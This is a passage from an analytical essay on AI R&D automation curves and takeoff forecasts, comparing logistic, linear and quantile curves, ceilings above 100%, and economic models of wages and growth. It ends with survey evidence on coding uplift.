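speed-up − 1 = 1.05 × o/(1 − o/20).

On METR's curve, speed-up − 1 equals o, which doubles at regular intervals if effective compute grows at a constant rate. On this curve, the denominator shrinks as o rises, so each doubling of speed-up − 1 takes less time than the last. At the same steepness, the doubling time is three-quarters of METR's when AI can do 87.5% of tasks, half at 95.5% and a quarter at 98.4%. The trend looks exponential for most of its course and then speeds up, and the AI Futures Project describes its full model the same way.

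The feedback loop gets stronger near the top for the same reason. When effective compute rises by 1%, the remaining share now falls by v × f/(1 − o/20) percent. This figure has no upper limit, whereas on METR's curve it never exceeds v. METR's result that the loop can't sustain itself on software alone therefore depends on a ceiling of exactly 100%. With a ceiling of 105% and the most favourable values in METR's ranges, the loop would sustain itself once AI could do 89% of the tasks. With α at 0.2, β at 0.6 and 1/v at 2.85, it would sustain itself only once AI could do 99.4% of them.

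### Fixing the curve

Three conditions determine the coding curve. The first is today's uplift, which sets how far along the curve AI is now. The second is the effective compute at which AI can do every coding task. The third is how task difficulty is distributed, which determines whether AI masters most tasks early and then faces a long tail of hard ones, or masters them all at nearly the same time.

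If today's share and the compute needed to reach 100% are both fixed, the ceiling controls the shape of the curve between them. Suppose AI can do half of coding today and all of it after another 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute. Halfway through those 4 OOMs, it can do 85% of coding if the ceiling is 105%, or 92% if the ceiling is 101%. In the second case, it needs the other 2 OOMs for the last 8%.

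The first version of the model set the compute needed for full coding automation by extrapolating the time horizon. The 2026 revision adds two other methods. Forecasters can extrapolate the leading AI company's revenue and guess how much it will earn when AI can do all coding, or they can estimate how fast uplift is growing today, fit the curve to that, and find where it crosses 100%.

The ceiling matters most with this last method because it determines where the crossing lies. The table shows the effect when the speed-up is 2 today and the speed-up minus 1 currently doubles every five months. It assumes that effective compute grows at a constant rate, tasks can't substitute for one another, and AI labour is unlimited.

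| Ceiling | OOMs from midpoint to full automation (1/v = 2.85) | Months from today to full automation |
|---|---|---|
| 120% | 2.0 | 16 |
| 110% | 2.9 | 20 |
| 105% | 3.7 | 23 |
| 101% | 5.7 | 34 |
| 100% | never | never |

Data from today can't distinguish a ceiling of 101% from one of 110%, yet the choice moves the date by more than a year.

### Why the speed-up stays finite

Amdahl's law gives an infinite speed-up at full automation because it assumes that automated tasks take no time. In the AI Futures Model, these tasks take computing power, and a company sets aside only part of its chips to run coding agents, so the speed-up is limited. In the median case, full automation makes coding 32 times as fast. The AI Futures Project thinks the real figure would be a little lower, partly because AI may do some coding tasks less efficiently than people.

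A simplified calculation shows how the limit affects the speed-up. Suppose the company's chips can supply 31 times as much coding labour as its human programmers, AI is equally good at every task it can do, ρ is −2, and people can move freely between tasks. The speed-ups are then as follows.

| Automated share | Unlimited AI labour | AI labour worth 31 human workforces |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8 | 2.8 |
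| 90% | 32 | 24 |
| 95% | 89 | 31 |
| 96.9% | 181 | 32 |
| 100% | unbounded | 32 |

At 96.9% automation, each remaining task gets as much labour from people as each automated task gets from AI. Automating more tasks then adds nothing, because the company is short of labour in general, not human labour in particular. In the actual model, progress on the last tasks still helps, because AI is inefficient at tasks it has only just become able to do and improves with further compute. But when AI labour is limited, the exact shape of the curve near 100% matters much less than Amdahl's law suggests.

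The date of the model's main milestone, the Automated Coder, still depends on reaching 100%. An Automated Coder is AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. At ρ = −2, tasks are complements, so AI that can't do one of them produces nothing on its own, however good it is at the rest. If the ceiling were exactly 100%, the curve would approach it without ever reaching it, and the company would keep its engineers forever, even when they did only a millionth of the work. This result is an artefact of the production function, since a real company that lost its programmers would probably find a way around a few missing tasks.

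### Is there a last coding task?

The AI Futures Project defends a ceiling above 100% because a ceiling of exactly 100% would mean that people remain better than AI at some important coding tasks at every level of effective compute. It considers this unrealistic and expects AI to be able to do all of them eventually.

Kwa, who chose a ceiling of 100% for METR's model, objects that 105% is arbitrary and says his own choice is more conservative. He is right that it is arbitrary, because the argument that AI will eventually do all coding supports any ceiling above 100% equally well, whether 100.1% or 150%.

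A ceiling of 100% is conservative in that it leads to later dates. It's also a strong assumption, because it rules out full automation and affects forecasts well below 100%. With the middle values of METR's ranges and effective compute growing 13-fold a year, AI reaches 99% in the autumn of 2031 with METR's ceiling of 100%, but in the autumn of 2029 with a ceiling of 105%. Both curves have the same steepness parameter, so the two-year difference comes from the higher ceiling, even though AI can never do more than 100% of tasks.

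For coding, the curve seems more likely to reach 100% at some finite amount of compute than to approach it forever, because human programmers do all of the tasks today with brains of limited size and a few decades of experience. This doesn't show how much compute the hardest task needs, which could be far more than developers can afford.

### Tasks in compute space

Economists have studied the same choice for the whole economy. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) order tasks by complexity, which they suggest measuring by the compute a machine needs to perform a task. (Most takeoff models instead order tasks by the compute needed to train the AI.) The maximum complexity machines can handle grows exponentially over time. The automated share is the share of tasks below that maximum, so the distribution of task complexity works as an automation curve.

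A hardest task can exist only if people don't keep inventing harder ones. Korinek and Suh address this by dividing work into very small pieces, so that new jobs only recombine existing ones. Prompt engineering, for example, consists of deciding what one wants, writing a request, reading the answer and judging it, all of which people did long before AI systems existed.

They compare two kinds of distribution. In the bounded case, complexity has a maximum because the human brain can do only a finite amount of computation. Their simulations spread the thresholds log-uniformly, as *GATE* does, and reach full automation after either 5 or 20 years. Those are the ends of the range that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave in 2023 for the arrival of AI that can do everything people can.

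In the unbounded case, complexity follows a Pareto distribution, on which the remaining share falls as a power of compute:

1 − f = E^(−λ),

with E measured relative to the easiest task. The smaller λ is, the thicker the tail of hard tasks. The upper part of METR's logistic curve has the same form, with λ equal to v.

Wages depend on whether labour is scarce. Machines and people are equally productive at any task that machines can do. While machines can do few tasks, there is plenty of capital for each of those tasks, and an extra worker is worth more than an extra machine. Once the automated share of tasks passes K/(K + L), where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour, workers compete directly with machines and earn the same return. The coding example had the same threshold, with K = 31 and L = 1.

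Wages can therefore fall before full automation. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, there is ten times as much capital as labour, so the threshold is 91%. Wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks and then fall by about 85%.

More investment raises K, which can delay the fall in wages but can't prevent it in the bounded case. Once machines can do everything, wages equal the return on machines no matter how much people save. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, the highest wage that investment could support is about 800 times the starting wage when machines can do 99% of tasks, but only just over a third of the starting wage when they can do 100%. Wages in their simulations never get near 800 times the starting wage, because automation outpaces investment. When full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three years, while output continues to grow, eventually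 by 18% a year.

### When an endless tail protects wages

With a Pareto tail, people always have some tasks left, but that alone doesn't keep their wages up. Their wages depend on how fast the remaining share of tasks shrinks compared with how fast capital can grow, which is 18% a year in Korinek and Suh's calibration.

| Rate at which the remaining share shrinks | Wages in the long run |
|---|---|
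| Up to 9% a year | Grow at twice that rate |
| Between 9% and 18% a year | Grow at twice the difference between that rate and 18% |
| Above 18% a year | Fall to the return on machines and stay there |

Faster automation is good for workers up to a point, because it makes better use of abundant capital. Wages grow fastest, at 18% a year, when the share of tasks not yet automated shrinks by 9% a year. In Korinek and Suh's "business-as-usual" scenario, that share shrinks by only 1% a year, and output and wages both grow at about the pace of the past century.

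On METR's curve, if effective compute kept growing 13-fold a year, the share of tasks AI can't do would eventually shrink at three to ten times the 18% limit. With 1/v at 2.85, wages would hold up only if effective compute grew by less than a factor of 1.7 a year. The curve describes AI R&D, and the wider economy probably has a thicker tail of hard tasks, so this isn't a forecast of wages. But it shows that wages could collapse under a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, even though AI would never be able to do every task.

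Korinek and Suh also simulate a mixture of the two distributions, in which machines quickly take over a large block of tasks but a long tail remains. Wages collapse at first, then start to rise by about the ninth year, when investment has caught up and labour is scarce again. A forecaster who saw only the first few years could easily mistake this path for one that ends in full automation.

The protection that an endless tail gives workers also depends on people being able to produce more of everything except labour. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, with a 10% share of output, investment has diminishing returns. Even in the business-as-usual scenario, wages then peak after about ten years, and labour stops being scarce after 25 years.

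Society could also choose to leave a tail of tasks unautomated. Korinek and Suh consider "nostalgic" jobs, such as those of priests and judges, which people might reserve for humans even if machines could do them. AI would then be used for less than 100% of tasks even once it could do them all. If there are enough such jobs, wages can keep growing after full automation becomes technically possible.

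### The last tasks as weak links

In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms automate a task only once machines are cheap enough, so the maximum share of tasks automated depends on how productive machines are compared with people at the hardest tasks.

Their examples of tasks that people may keep for at least several decades include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sport. These tasks are very different from coding. Some require a body, and sports audiences presumably want to watch humans. One can therefore consistently expect a ceiling above 100% for coding and below 100% for the economy.

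Even a small share of tasks left unautomated can greatly limit output. Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, which corresponds to ρ of about −2.3. If machines became infinitely productive at 95% of tasks and nothing else changed, output would rise only 3.6-fold. Infinitely productive machines for all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy, would raise output by 18%. For software, at 2% of the economy, the gain would be under 1%.

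These calculations hold the output of the other tasks fixed. In practice, workers displaced by automation could move to the remaining tasks and raise output further. The low figures are therefore best read as the effect of automation before the economy adjusts.

Jones and Tonetti simulate three long-run cases. Machines take over every task in finite time, the remaining share shrinks towards zero without reaching it, or people keep 3% of tasks forever. The full-automation case uses the same method as the AI Futures Project's ceiling. Jones and Tonetti set the share of tasks that machines never take over to minus 3%, so the curve would continue to 103% if tasks didn't run out at 100%.

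They combine each tail with two assumptions about how fast machines improve. In the slower calibration, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in American private business as a whole. In the faster one, machines everywhere improve 9.5 points a year faster than people, as they have in the computer industry.

| Tail | Growth if machines improve as in private business | Growth if machines improve as in the computer industry |
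|---|---|---|
| Machines take over all tasks in finite time | Explodes, but not in the next 75 years | Explodes before 2060 |
| The remaining share shrinks towards zero | Approaches 19% a year very slowly | Explodes before 2060 |
| People keep 3% of tasks | Eventually falls to about 0.5% a year | Eventually falls to about 0.5% a year |

The 0.5% is the rate at which people get better at their own tasks. Once machines are nearly unlimited at everything else, only human improvement can raise output per person.

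In the slower calibration, the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, and income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be if growth stayed constant. The tail of the curve therefore determines the long-run outcome but has almost no effect that people alive today would notice. With faster improvement, the tail matters within a few decades.

The middle row is the least certain. Growth explodes there if a number that combines the returns to research with the gains from automation is above 1. That number is 0.95 in the slower calibration and 2.06 in the faster one. In a version that Jones and Tonetti circulated two months earlier, in January 2026, it was 1.40 for private business, so growth exploded there too. They then lowered the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily tasks can replace one another, from 0.5 to 0.3 and recalibrated the model. When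 people never quite run out of tasks, the result depends on this elasticity, which economists find hard to measure.

Critics who expect faster growth tend to dispute the timing of automation more than the tail of the curve. In a later revision of the model, growth in the fastest scenario reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The blogger expects at least 30% by then, predicting that automation will come earlier than Jones assumes. If that is right, the economy will also reach the tail, where the curves differ, much sooner.

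Weak links may delay the benefits of AI without delaying the dangers. Jones points out that damaging one link can do great harm when a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Someone could use AI that is superhuman only at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory, long before AI can do all the tasks that faster growth requires.

### A tail that shrinks as people work

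All of these models treat a task's difficulty for machines as fixed. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) makes it depend on data. People and machines generate data each time they do a task, and the data make machines better at it. Machine productivity on a task is proportional to D^η, where D is the accumulated data and η, between 0 and 1, measures how slowly the returns to data diminish. Firms use machines for a task once they are cheaper than workers.

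If tasks can't substitute for one another too easily (the condition is an elasticity of at most 1/η), the automated share approaches 100% but never reaches it. Farboodi and colleagues prove that, with a fixed stock of capital, the share of tasks that people do eventually falls as a power of time:

1 − f is proportional to t^(−η/(1−η)).

This tail is much thicker than METR's or Korinek and Suh's. In their curves, if compute grows at a constant rate, the remaining share eventually shrinks by a constant percentage each year. Here it falls as a power of time, so the percentage decline gets smaller each year. At η = 0.2, the value in most of Farboodi and colleagues' illustrations, the exponent is −1/4, so the elapsed time must grow 16-fold to halve the remaining share and 10,000-fold to cut it to a tenth. At η = 0.5, cutting it to a tenth requires only a tenfold increase.

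In one simulation, automation advances at a nearly constant pace early on and tapers off only when machines do about 95% of tasks. The people still working do tasks that machines could do, but machines are too expensive or too inefficient to be worth using there.

Wages stagnate in this model, although people never run out of tasks. People make tasks easier to automate by doing them, and in the long run the loss of tasks exactly cancels the gain from more productive machines. In Korinek and Suh's model, hard tasks stay hard to automate, so wages can rise forever if the tail is thick enough.

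The results reverse when tasks substitute for one another very easily. At η = 0.2, this means an elasticity above 5, well above the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use. If tasks also differ enough in how well machines can use data, firms concentrate machines on the tasks that already have the most data. The other tasks never catch up, automation stops short of 100% and wages grow without limit. This happens only if each task's data is useless for other tasks. If data from any task can help with any other, even through a chain of related tasks, the automated share approaches 100% however easily tasks substitute.

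That seems closer to how current AI works, since developers train one system on data from many kinds of work. The assumption of fixed capital looks less realistic. When Farboodi and colleagues let people invest in more machines, growth explodes in finite time, but wages still stagnate.

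## The same end points with different curves between them

Takeoff models differ in more than their automation curves, such as in their forecasts of chips, staff and the returns to research, so comparing the dates they predict doesn't isolate the effect of the curve. In the illustration below, only the curve changes.

Suppose AI can do 20% of the tasks in AI research today, and all or nearly all of them after another 4 OOMs of effective compute. Four curves connect those points. The straight line (the form *GATE* uses) and the logistic curve both reach 99% at 4 OOMs rather than 100%, because a logistic curve with a ceiling of exactly 100% never reaches full automation. The quantile curve from Davidson's table reaches 100% at 4 OOMs, as it does with his default gap. The single step stays at 20% until 4 OOMs and then jumps.

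| | Straight line | Logistic | Quantile curve | Single step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOMs to 50% automation | 1.52 | 0.93 | 1.71 | 4 |
| OOMs to 90% automation | 3.54 | 2.40 | 3.54 | 4 |
| Speed-up at 2 OOMs | 2.5 | 6.0 | 2.3 | 1.25 |
| Speed-up at 3 OOMs | 4.8 | 23 | 4.6 | 1.25 |

The speed-ups follow Amdahl's law, 1/(1 − f). The line and the quantile curve are never more than four percentage points apart, so Davidson's rising slope makes little difference between 20% and 100%. The logistic is above the line everywhere between the end points. Its odds of automation grow about 4.5-fold with each OOM, so it reaches 96% at 3 OOMs, where the line is at 79%.

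### From compute to years

As in the five-block example, effective compute would grow by 1 OOM a year without help from AI, and the speed-up multiplies this rate. If x is the number of OOMs above today's level, then x grows by 1/(1 − f) OOMs a year, and each small step dx takes (1 − f)dx years. The crossing time is therefore the area under the remaining share:

T = ∫₀⁴ (1 − f(x)) dx.

With the straight line, the remaining share falls evenly from 80% to 1%. It averages 40.5%, so the crossing takes 4 × 0.405 = 1.62 years. The crossing takes 1.07 years with the logistic, 1.69 with the quantile curve and 3.2 with the step. Without AI help, it would take 4 years.

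A footnote in the Open Philanthropy version of Davidson's report contains a similar calculation, in which the remaining distance shrinks from 1 to 0 and the speed is one divided by that distance. Crossing the last 80% then takes 0.32 seconds instead of 0.8. That is 2.5 times as fast, which matches Davidson's full simulations. The straight line here gives almost the same ratio, 4/1.62.

After one year, the share of tasks AI can do is 90% on the logistic curve, 50% on the line, 46% on the quantile curve and 20% on the step. Nine months later, it has passed 99% on all three smooth curves.

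The logistic is faster because it automates the early tasks sooner, and those take most of the time. On the line, AI spends 61% of the crossing time below 50% automation, where research is less than twice as fast as it would be without AI, so bringing those tasks forward saves months. Delaying the last tasks adds little time because research is by then at least ten times as fast. Going from 90% to 99% automation takes 1.6 OOMs on the logistic and less than half an OOM on the other two smooth curves, but the logistic takes only 23 days to do this, compared with 8 or 9 for the others.

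Neither figure is realistic, because a large training run takes months, and a single new model could take AI from below 90% to above 99% on any of these curves. This problem affects the totals less, because most of the time passes while progress is still slow.

Letting tasks partly replace one another shortens the crossing on every curve. At ρ = −2, it takes 1.2 years on the line, 0.7 on the logistic, 1.2 on the quantile curve and 2.9 on the step. The order stays the same. No other rule would make the crossing faster on the line than on the logistic, as long as more automation never slows research, because AI on the logistic can do more tasks at every point along the way.

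### Fixing the curves at other points

The logistic's advantage depends on which two points the curves share. A forecaster may know more about the early part of the curve than the end. Suppose all three smooth curves pass through 20% today and 50% after 1.52 OOMs, and differ after that.

| | Straight line | Logistic | Quantile curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOMs to 99% automation | 4.0 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
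| Years to 99% automation | 1.62 | 1.75 | 1.49 |

The order is now reversed. The logistic requires almost twice as many additional OOMs of compute as the quantile curve, though it takes only three months longer. The logistic therefore gives a faster takeoff only if the forecaster has fixed the far end of the curve, and it is the conservative choice only if they have fixed the near end.

The choice of 99% as the end point also matters. If both curves instead reach 99.9% at 4 OOMs, the line's crossing time barely changes, but the logistic's falls from 1.07 years to 0.78. The logistic has to be steeper to get that close to its ceiling over the same 4 OOMs, so all the earlier tasks are automated sooner. A forecaster who fits a logistic to a guess about "nearly full automation" should say exactly what share that means.

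### What weakens the feedback

Multiplying all growth by 1/(1 − f) exaggerates what AI research can do. The next table shows the crossing time in years under more cautious rules, using the original end points.

| Rule | Straight line | Logistic | Quantile curve | Single step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up multiplies all growth | 1.62 | 1.07 | 1.69 | 3.20 |
| Only algorithmic progress speeds up | 1.97 | 1.32 | 2.04 | 3.46 |
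| AI labour worth at most 4 human workforces | 1.71 | 1.36 | 1.78 | 3.20 |
| Experiments are half of research and don't speed up | 2.81 | 2.53 | 2.84 | 3.60 |
| Speed-up raised to the power 0.3 | 2.90 | 2.37 | 2.93 | 3.74 |
| Power 0.3, and research gets harder | 3.53 | 3.26 | 3.52 | 3.95 |

**Hardware.** Developers can use better software in research almost immediately, as Chan and colleagues point out, but better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. In the second row, AI therefore speeds up only algorithmic progress. At METR's growth rates for early 2026, algorithms account for about 63% of growth on the log scale. The growth rate becomes 0.37 + 0.63/(1 − f) OOMs a year, which adds about three months to the time for the logistic and four months for the line.

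The split between algorithms and hardware is uncertain. In Davidson's 2023 forecast, software contributes only about two-fifths of growth once the largest training run can't take a bigger share of the world's chips. With that split, the line takes 2.3 years and the logistic takes 1.6. That gap in years is larger than under the basic rule, so slow hardware doesn't make the curves more alike.

A limited supply of AI labour caps the speed-up, as in the coding example. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes the share of tasks AI can do from the amount of research supplied by each unit of compute used to run AI. If the stock of chips is fixed and AI gets no more efficient, automating more tasks only spreads the same AI labour over more tasks.

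If AI labour is worth four human workforces, people and AI together make five, so the speed-up stops at 5, which it reaches at 80% automation. This limit lengthens the logistic's crossing time by 27% and the line's by 6%. The logistic slows more because more than half of its 4 OOMs lie above 80% automation, where progress is now steady instead of accelerating. A fixed limit is too strict, though, because better algorithms also let the same chips do more work.

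In Tadepalli's calibration, AI's efficiency improves only slightly faster than sustained acceleration requires. Each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and the minimum is 2. The automated share rises comfortably fast enough, so efficiency is the tighter limit in 80% of the simulations. The 2.1 estimate is very uncertain because published figures for efficiency progress differ by a factor of about ten.

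**Compute for experiments.** Researchers need chips to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) asked how far extra labour can make up for scarce research compute. They studied how four AI companies changed their ratio of compute to staff between 2014 and 2024, as computing became cheaper relative to wages. Using raw compute, they estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means labour and compute replace each other easily. The estimate fell to about zero when they instead counted the experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. At that value, extra labour is useless without more experiments.

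If the second estimate is right, the crossing takes 4 years on every curve, because automation adds only labour. The data don't settle which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. That assumption especially weakens the second estimate, because it amounts to holding the number of large experiments constant. The answer also depends on how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments to large models, which Chan and colleagues consider an open question.

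The table uses an intermediate case in which experiments make up half of research and AI can't speed them up. They act like tasks that nobody automates, so the speed-up is 1/(0.5 + 0.5(1 − f)), which never exceeds 2. Each crossing time is halfway between its original value and 4 years. If experiments were 80% of research, the slowest and fastest smooth curves would be only about six weeks apart.

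A little evidence supports a share that high. METR (2026) had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks its set-up was inefficient, because the agents had constant access to powerful chips and probably ran more experiments than they needed. The figure is also a share of cost rather than time, so it is weak support for the bottleneck.

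**Diminishing returns to labour.** Because doubling the workforce doesn't double the pace of research, the fifth row raises the speed-up to the power 0.3, near the top of METR's range and the value that Davidson and Houlden used for extra researchers working in parallel. On the straight line, the remaining share is 0.8 − 0.1975x, so

T = ∫₀⁴ (0.8 − 0.1975x)^0.3 dx = (0.8^1.3 − 0.01^1.3)/(1.3 × 0.1975) = 2.90 years.

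AI's help now saves 1.1 years on the line instead of 2.4. The logistic still takes less time than the line, but the gap shrinks from 34% to 18%. The long stretch near the top, which hardly mattered before, now takes up a quarter of the logistic's crossing time. Going from 90% to 99% takes seven months on the logistic and just over two months on the line.

**Harder research.** The last row adds the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Growth of 1 OOM a year without AI already assumes that companies add enough staff and chips to offset this difficulty. Progress that AI brings forward gets ahead of that schedule, which makes further progress harder. With METR's β at 0.6, and with all growth treated as algorithmic to keep the calculation simple, the crossing time T solves

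(10^(βT) − 1)/(β ln 10) = ∫₀⁴ 10^(βx) (1 − f)^0.3 dx.

The factor 10^(βx) gives later OOMs much more weight, so getting through the early tasks quickly matters less. The three smooth curves give crossing times within about three months of one another, and the step takes only five months longer than the line. Under these assumptions, AI's help shortens the crossing by less than a fifth on any curve, and the choice among the smooth curves has little effect on the forecast date.

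### The form and the width of the gap

Under the basic rule, the crossing time is proportional to the width of the gap, so Davidson's range of 1 to 8 OOMs gives an eightfold range of crossing times, from 0.4 to 3.2 years on the straight line. Replacing the logistic with the quantile curve lengthens the crossing by 58%, as much as widening the gap from 4 OOMs to 6.3. With the speed-up raised to the power 0.3, the same replacement adds only 24%, as much as widening the gap from 4 OOMs to 5, but the range of crossing times from Davidson's gap widths is still eightfold.

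The width of the gap matters even more if research gets harder. According to a footnote in the Open Philanthropy version, the simple speed-up is roughly right for a narrow gap but may be far too high for a wide one. Under the last rule in the table, doubling the gap from 4 to 8 OOMs more than doubles the line's crossing time, from 3.5 years to 7.4, because AI helps less as the easier ideas run out.

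These results fit Davidson's ranking of what affects takeoff speed, which puts the compute needed for full automation first, the gap second and the penalty for adding researchers in parallel third. They also support his suspicion that the gap matters more than the curve's shape, at least for the total time. The exception is the single step, which takes about three times as long as the logistic under the basic rule.

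The form matters more for what happens between the end points. Halfway across the gap, the speed-up is 2.5 on the line and 6.0 on the logistic, however wide the gap is. The stretch from 90% to 99% takes up 40% of the logistic's gap and 11% of the line's. A forecaster who wants to know how much AI will help researchers in the next year or two, or how long people will keep a few essential tasks, therefore needs the right form as well as the right gap width.

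Real forecasts that differ in the shape of the curve tend to differ in its width too. The logistic in this comparison has a 1/v of 1.54, close to the steepest that METR considers plausible. At the middle of METR's range, going from 20% to 99% takes 7.4 OOMs instead of 4. The crossing then takes 2.0 years under the basic rule, which is longer than on the 4-OOM straight line, even though a 4-OOM logistic is faster than that line.

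## What the evidence says about the shape

Choosing between these curves requires measurements of the automated share at several levels of effective compute. Before 2025, AI did so little of the work that there was hardly anything to measure. Since then, researchers have published workers' ratings of AI output, staff surveys, counts of code, and one company's estimate of how much of its research AI leads. These sources imply steepness values that differ by a factor of about 17, and they provide very little evidence about the top of the curve.

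### Many curves through the same points

Suppose a forecaster measures the automated share at 10%, and then at 30% after effective compute has grown by 2 OOMs. The table shows four curves that pass through those two points. The exponential multiplies the share by the same factor with each OOM until the share reaches 100%. The asymmetric curve has the formula f = 2^(−(E_half/E)^v).

| Curve | Share midway between the measurements | OOMs from 30% to 50% | OOMs from 30% to 99% |
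|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 17.3% | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| Logistic | 17.9% | 1.3 | 8.1 |
| Asymmetric | 18.9% | 1.7 | 14.8 |
| Straight line | 20.0% | 2.0 | 6.9 |

A third measurement, midway between the other two, would have to be accurate to within about half a percentage point to distinguish neighbouring curves. But METR's estimate for AI R&D in January 2026 ranged from 25% to 50%.

The exponential and logistic curves are close together while the share of tasks automated is small. On a logistic curve, the odds of automation (the automated share divided by the remaining share) grow exponentially with each order of magnitude of effective compute, and when the share is small, the odds almost equal it. At 10% automation the odds are 0.11, and at 30% they are 0.43.

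Early data constrain the slope. All four curves gain 20 percentage points over the 2 OOMs, which is enough to predict the next OOM fairly well. But how much more compute it takes to reach 99% depends mostly on the choice of formula. If the second measurement should have been 25% instead of 30%, the logistic reaches 99% after 10.4 further OOMs instead of 8.1, whereas switching from the exponential to the asymmetric curve adds more than 12 OOMs.

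### Worker ratings and the length of tasks

The broadest evidence on how AI's success varies across tasks comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026). They took from the US Department of Labor's list of work tasks those on which a language model could save at least 10% of the time. For 6,648 of these, they collected ratings of answers from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. The raters had worked in the relevant occupation for at least six months and weren't told that AI had written the answers. They scored each answer from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager would accept it without edits. About 60% of the 60,845 ratings were 7 or more.

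Mertens and colleagues fitted a logistic curve relating the success rate to the logarithm of the time a person needs for the task. Each tenfold increase in that time lowers the log-odds of success (the natural logarithm of the odds) by 0.27. A model that succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks would therefore succeed on about 53% of ten-hour tasks. The same analysis of the data behind METR's 2025 time-horizon study gives a drop of 1.08, which would take the success rate from 60% to 34%.

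The real contrast is probably larger, because pooling AI models of very different ability flattens a curve. Hilton fitted METR's data one model at a time, and those fits correspond to drops of between 1.6 and 2.5 per tenfold increase. When Mertens and colleagues fitted each AI model in their own data separately, they found few slopes much steeper than the pooled one.

They call the flat pattern a "rising tide" and the steep one a "crashing wave", because in the steep one AI would quickly go from failing to succeeding at tasks of a given length. They also looked for errors that could make their slope too flat. Removing the shortest tasks from METR's data hardly changes its slope, which falls to 0.99. Workers' estimates of how long tasks take would have to be off by a typical factor of 5.5 to explain the gap, which seems implausible.

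Their preferred explanation is that METR's tasks in software and research are more deterministic than office work. But the slope they found for computing and mathematical occupations is only 0.29, about the same as overall. The format of the tasks may matter more than the field. Each of their tasks came with all the necessary information, and the models had to answer in at most 700 words, without opening files or running programs. An AI agent has many more chances to go wrong in METR's tasks.

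The effect of a flat slope on an automation curve depends on how people handle failures. If answers are easy to check, workers can keep those that are good enough and redo the rest, so the automated share is close to the average success rate and rises gradually. But if a task is worth automating only when AI succeeds 98% of the time, a flat slope means that tasks of every length reach that threshold at nearly the same time.

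Success rates at the frontier range from 67% on six-minute tasks to 44% on five-day tasks, a difference of 0.95 in log-odds. With newer models, the log-odds of success rise by 0.41 a year at every task length. If that trend continued, all these tasks would cross any fixed standard of reliability within roughly 2.3 years of one another. But AI would reach the 98% standard on 90-minute tasks only in about 2033. The automation curve would therefore stay near zero for years and then rise steeply, even though success rates rose smoothly. Tasks also differ in ways other than length, which would spread the crossings further apart.

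The flat slope also makes one popular measure of progress misleading: the time horizon, or the length of task that AI completes at a given success rate. When the curve is nearly flat, a slight rise in success lengthens the horizon greatly. In this data set, the horizon doubles every 2.7 months, which is roughly 22-fold growth a year. Kwa uses a slower rate of eightfold a year for METR's time horizon. But with the slopes from Hilton's fits, even that slower growth adds 1.5 to 2.3 a year to the log-odds of success on software tasks of a fixed length, several times the 0.41 in the worker ratings. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to track success rates.

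The horizontal axis in this study is task length, whereas an automation curve uses effective compute. The study's closest measure of compute is model size, split at 100 billion parameters. The larger models' estimated advantage in log-odds is about 0.37 on one-hour tasks but only about 0.19 on 100-hour tasks. Newer models, in contrast, beat older ones by nearly the same amount at every length. Model size and release date are imperfect stand-ins for training compute and algorithmic efficiency, but the results are some evidence against treating these two parts of effective compute as interchangeable. A given OOM of effective compute might automate different tasks depending on whether it came from a larger model or a better method.

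Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88% to 97% on most of the tasks by 2030, if the trend continues. They warn that other functional forms could give different dates near the top of the curve. The one alternative they tried, an asymmetric curve based on the Weibull form, fits about as well and gives similar projections through 2030.

### Uplift in surveys and code

Uplift gives a more direct measure of the steepness. Under Amdahl's law, uplift minus 1 equals the odds of automation, so we can calculate the steepness by comparing the growth of those odds with the growth of effective compute.

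The AI Futures Project's summer 2026 forecast uses this method and draws mainly on surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated their uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up their coding. Uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus 1 therefore grew from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. Part of the rise came from Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's usual trend, and correcting for this lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo's median for the doubling time is 5 months, partly because he defers to Lifland and Greenblatt, who think uplift is growing more slowly.

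His estimate of today's coding uplift, 2, is a compromise between a METR study's 1.04 to 1.2 and the survey's 4. METR thinks its results are too low, because developers who expected AI to help a lot were less willing to join a study that might make them work without it. Greenblatt's private estimate for all AI R&D labour is 1.7.

Self-reports have a poor record. In METR's early-2025 trial, open-source developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the survey provides little evidence about risk, citing the small sample, the coarse questions, their framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

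The AI Futures Project replies that a bias affects the doubling time only if it grows. This is true if employees exaggerate uplift minus 1 by a constant factor, but not if they exaggerate the uplift itself. The developers in METR's trial overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5, and dividing the survey figures by 1.5 turns 1.25 into 0.83 and 4 into 2.7. Staff would then have gone from a slowdown to a large speed-up, and the doubling time would have no meaning. Estimates of growth from a base this close to zero are sensitive to bias in either direction.

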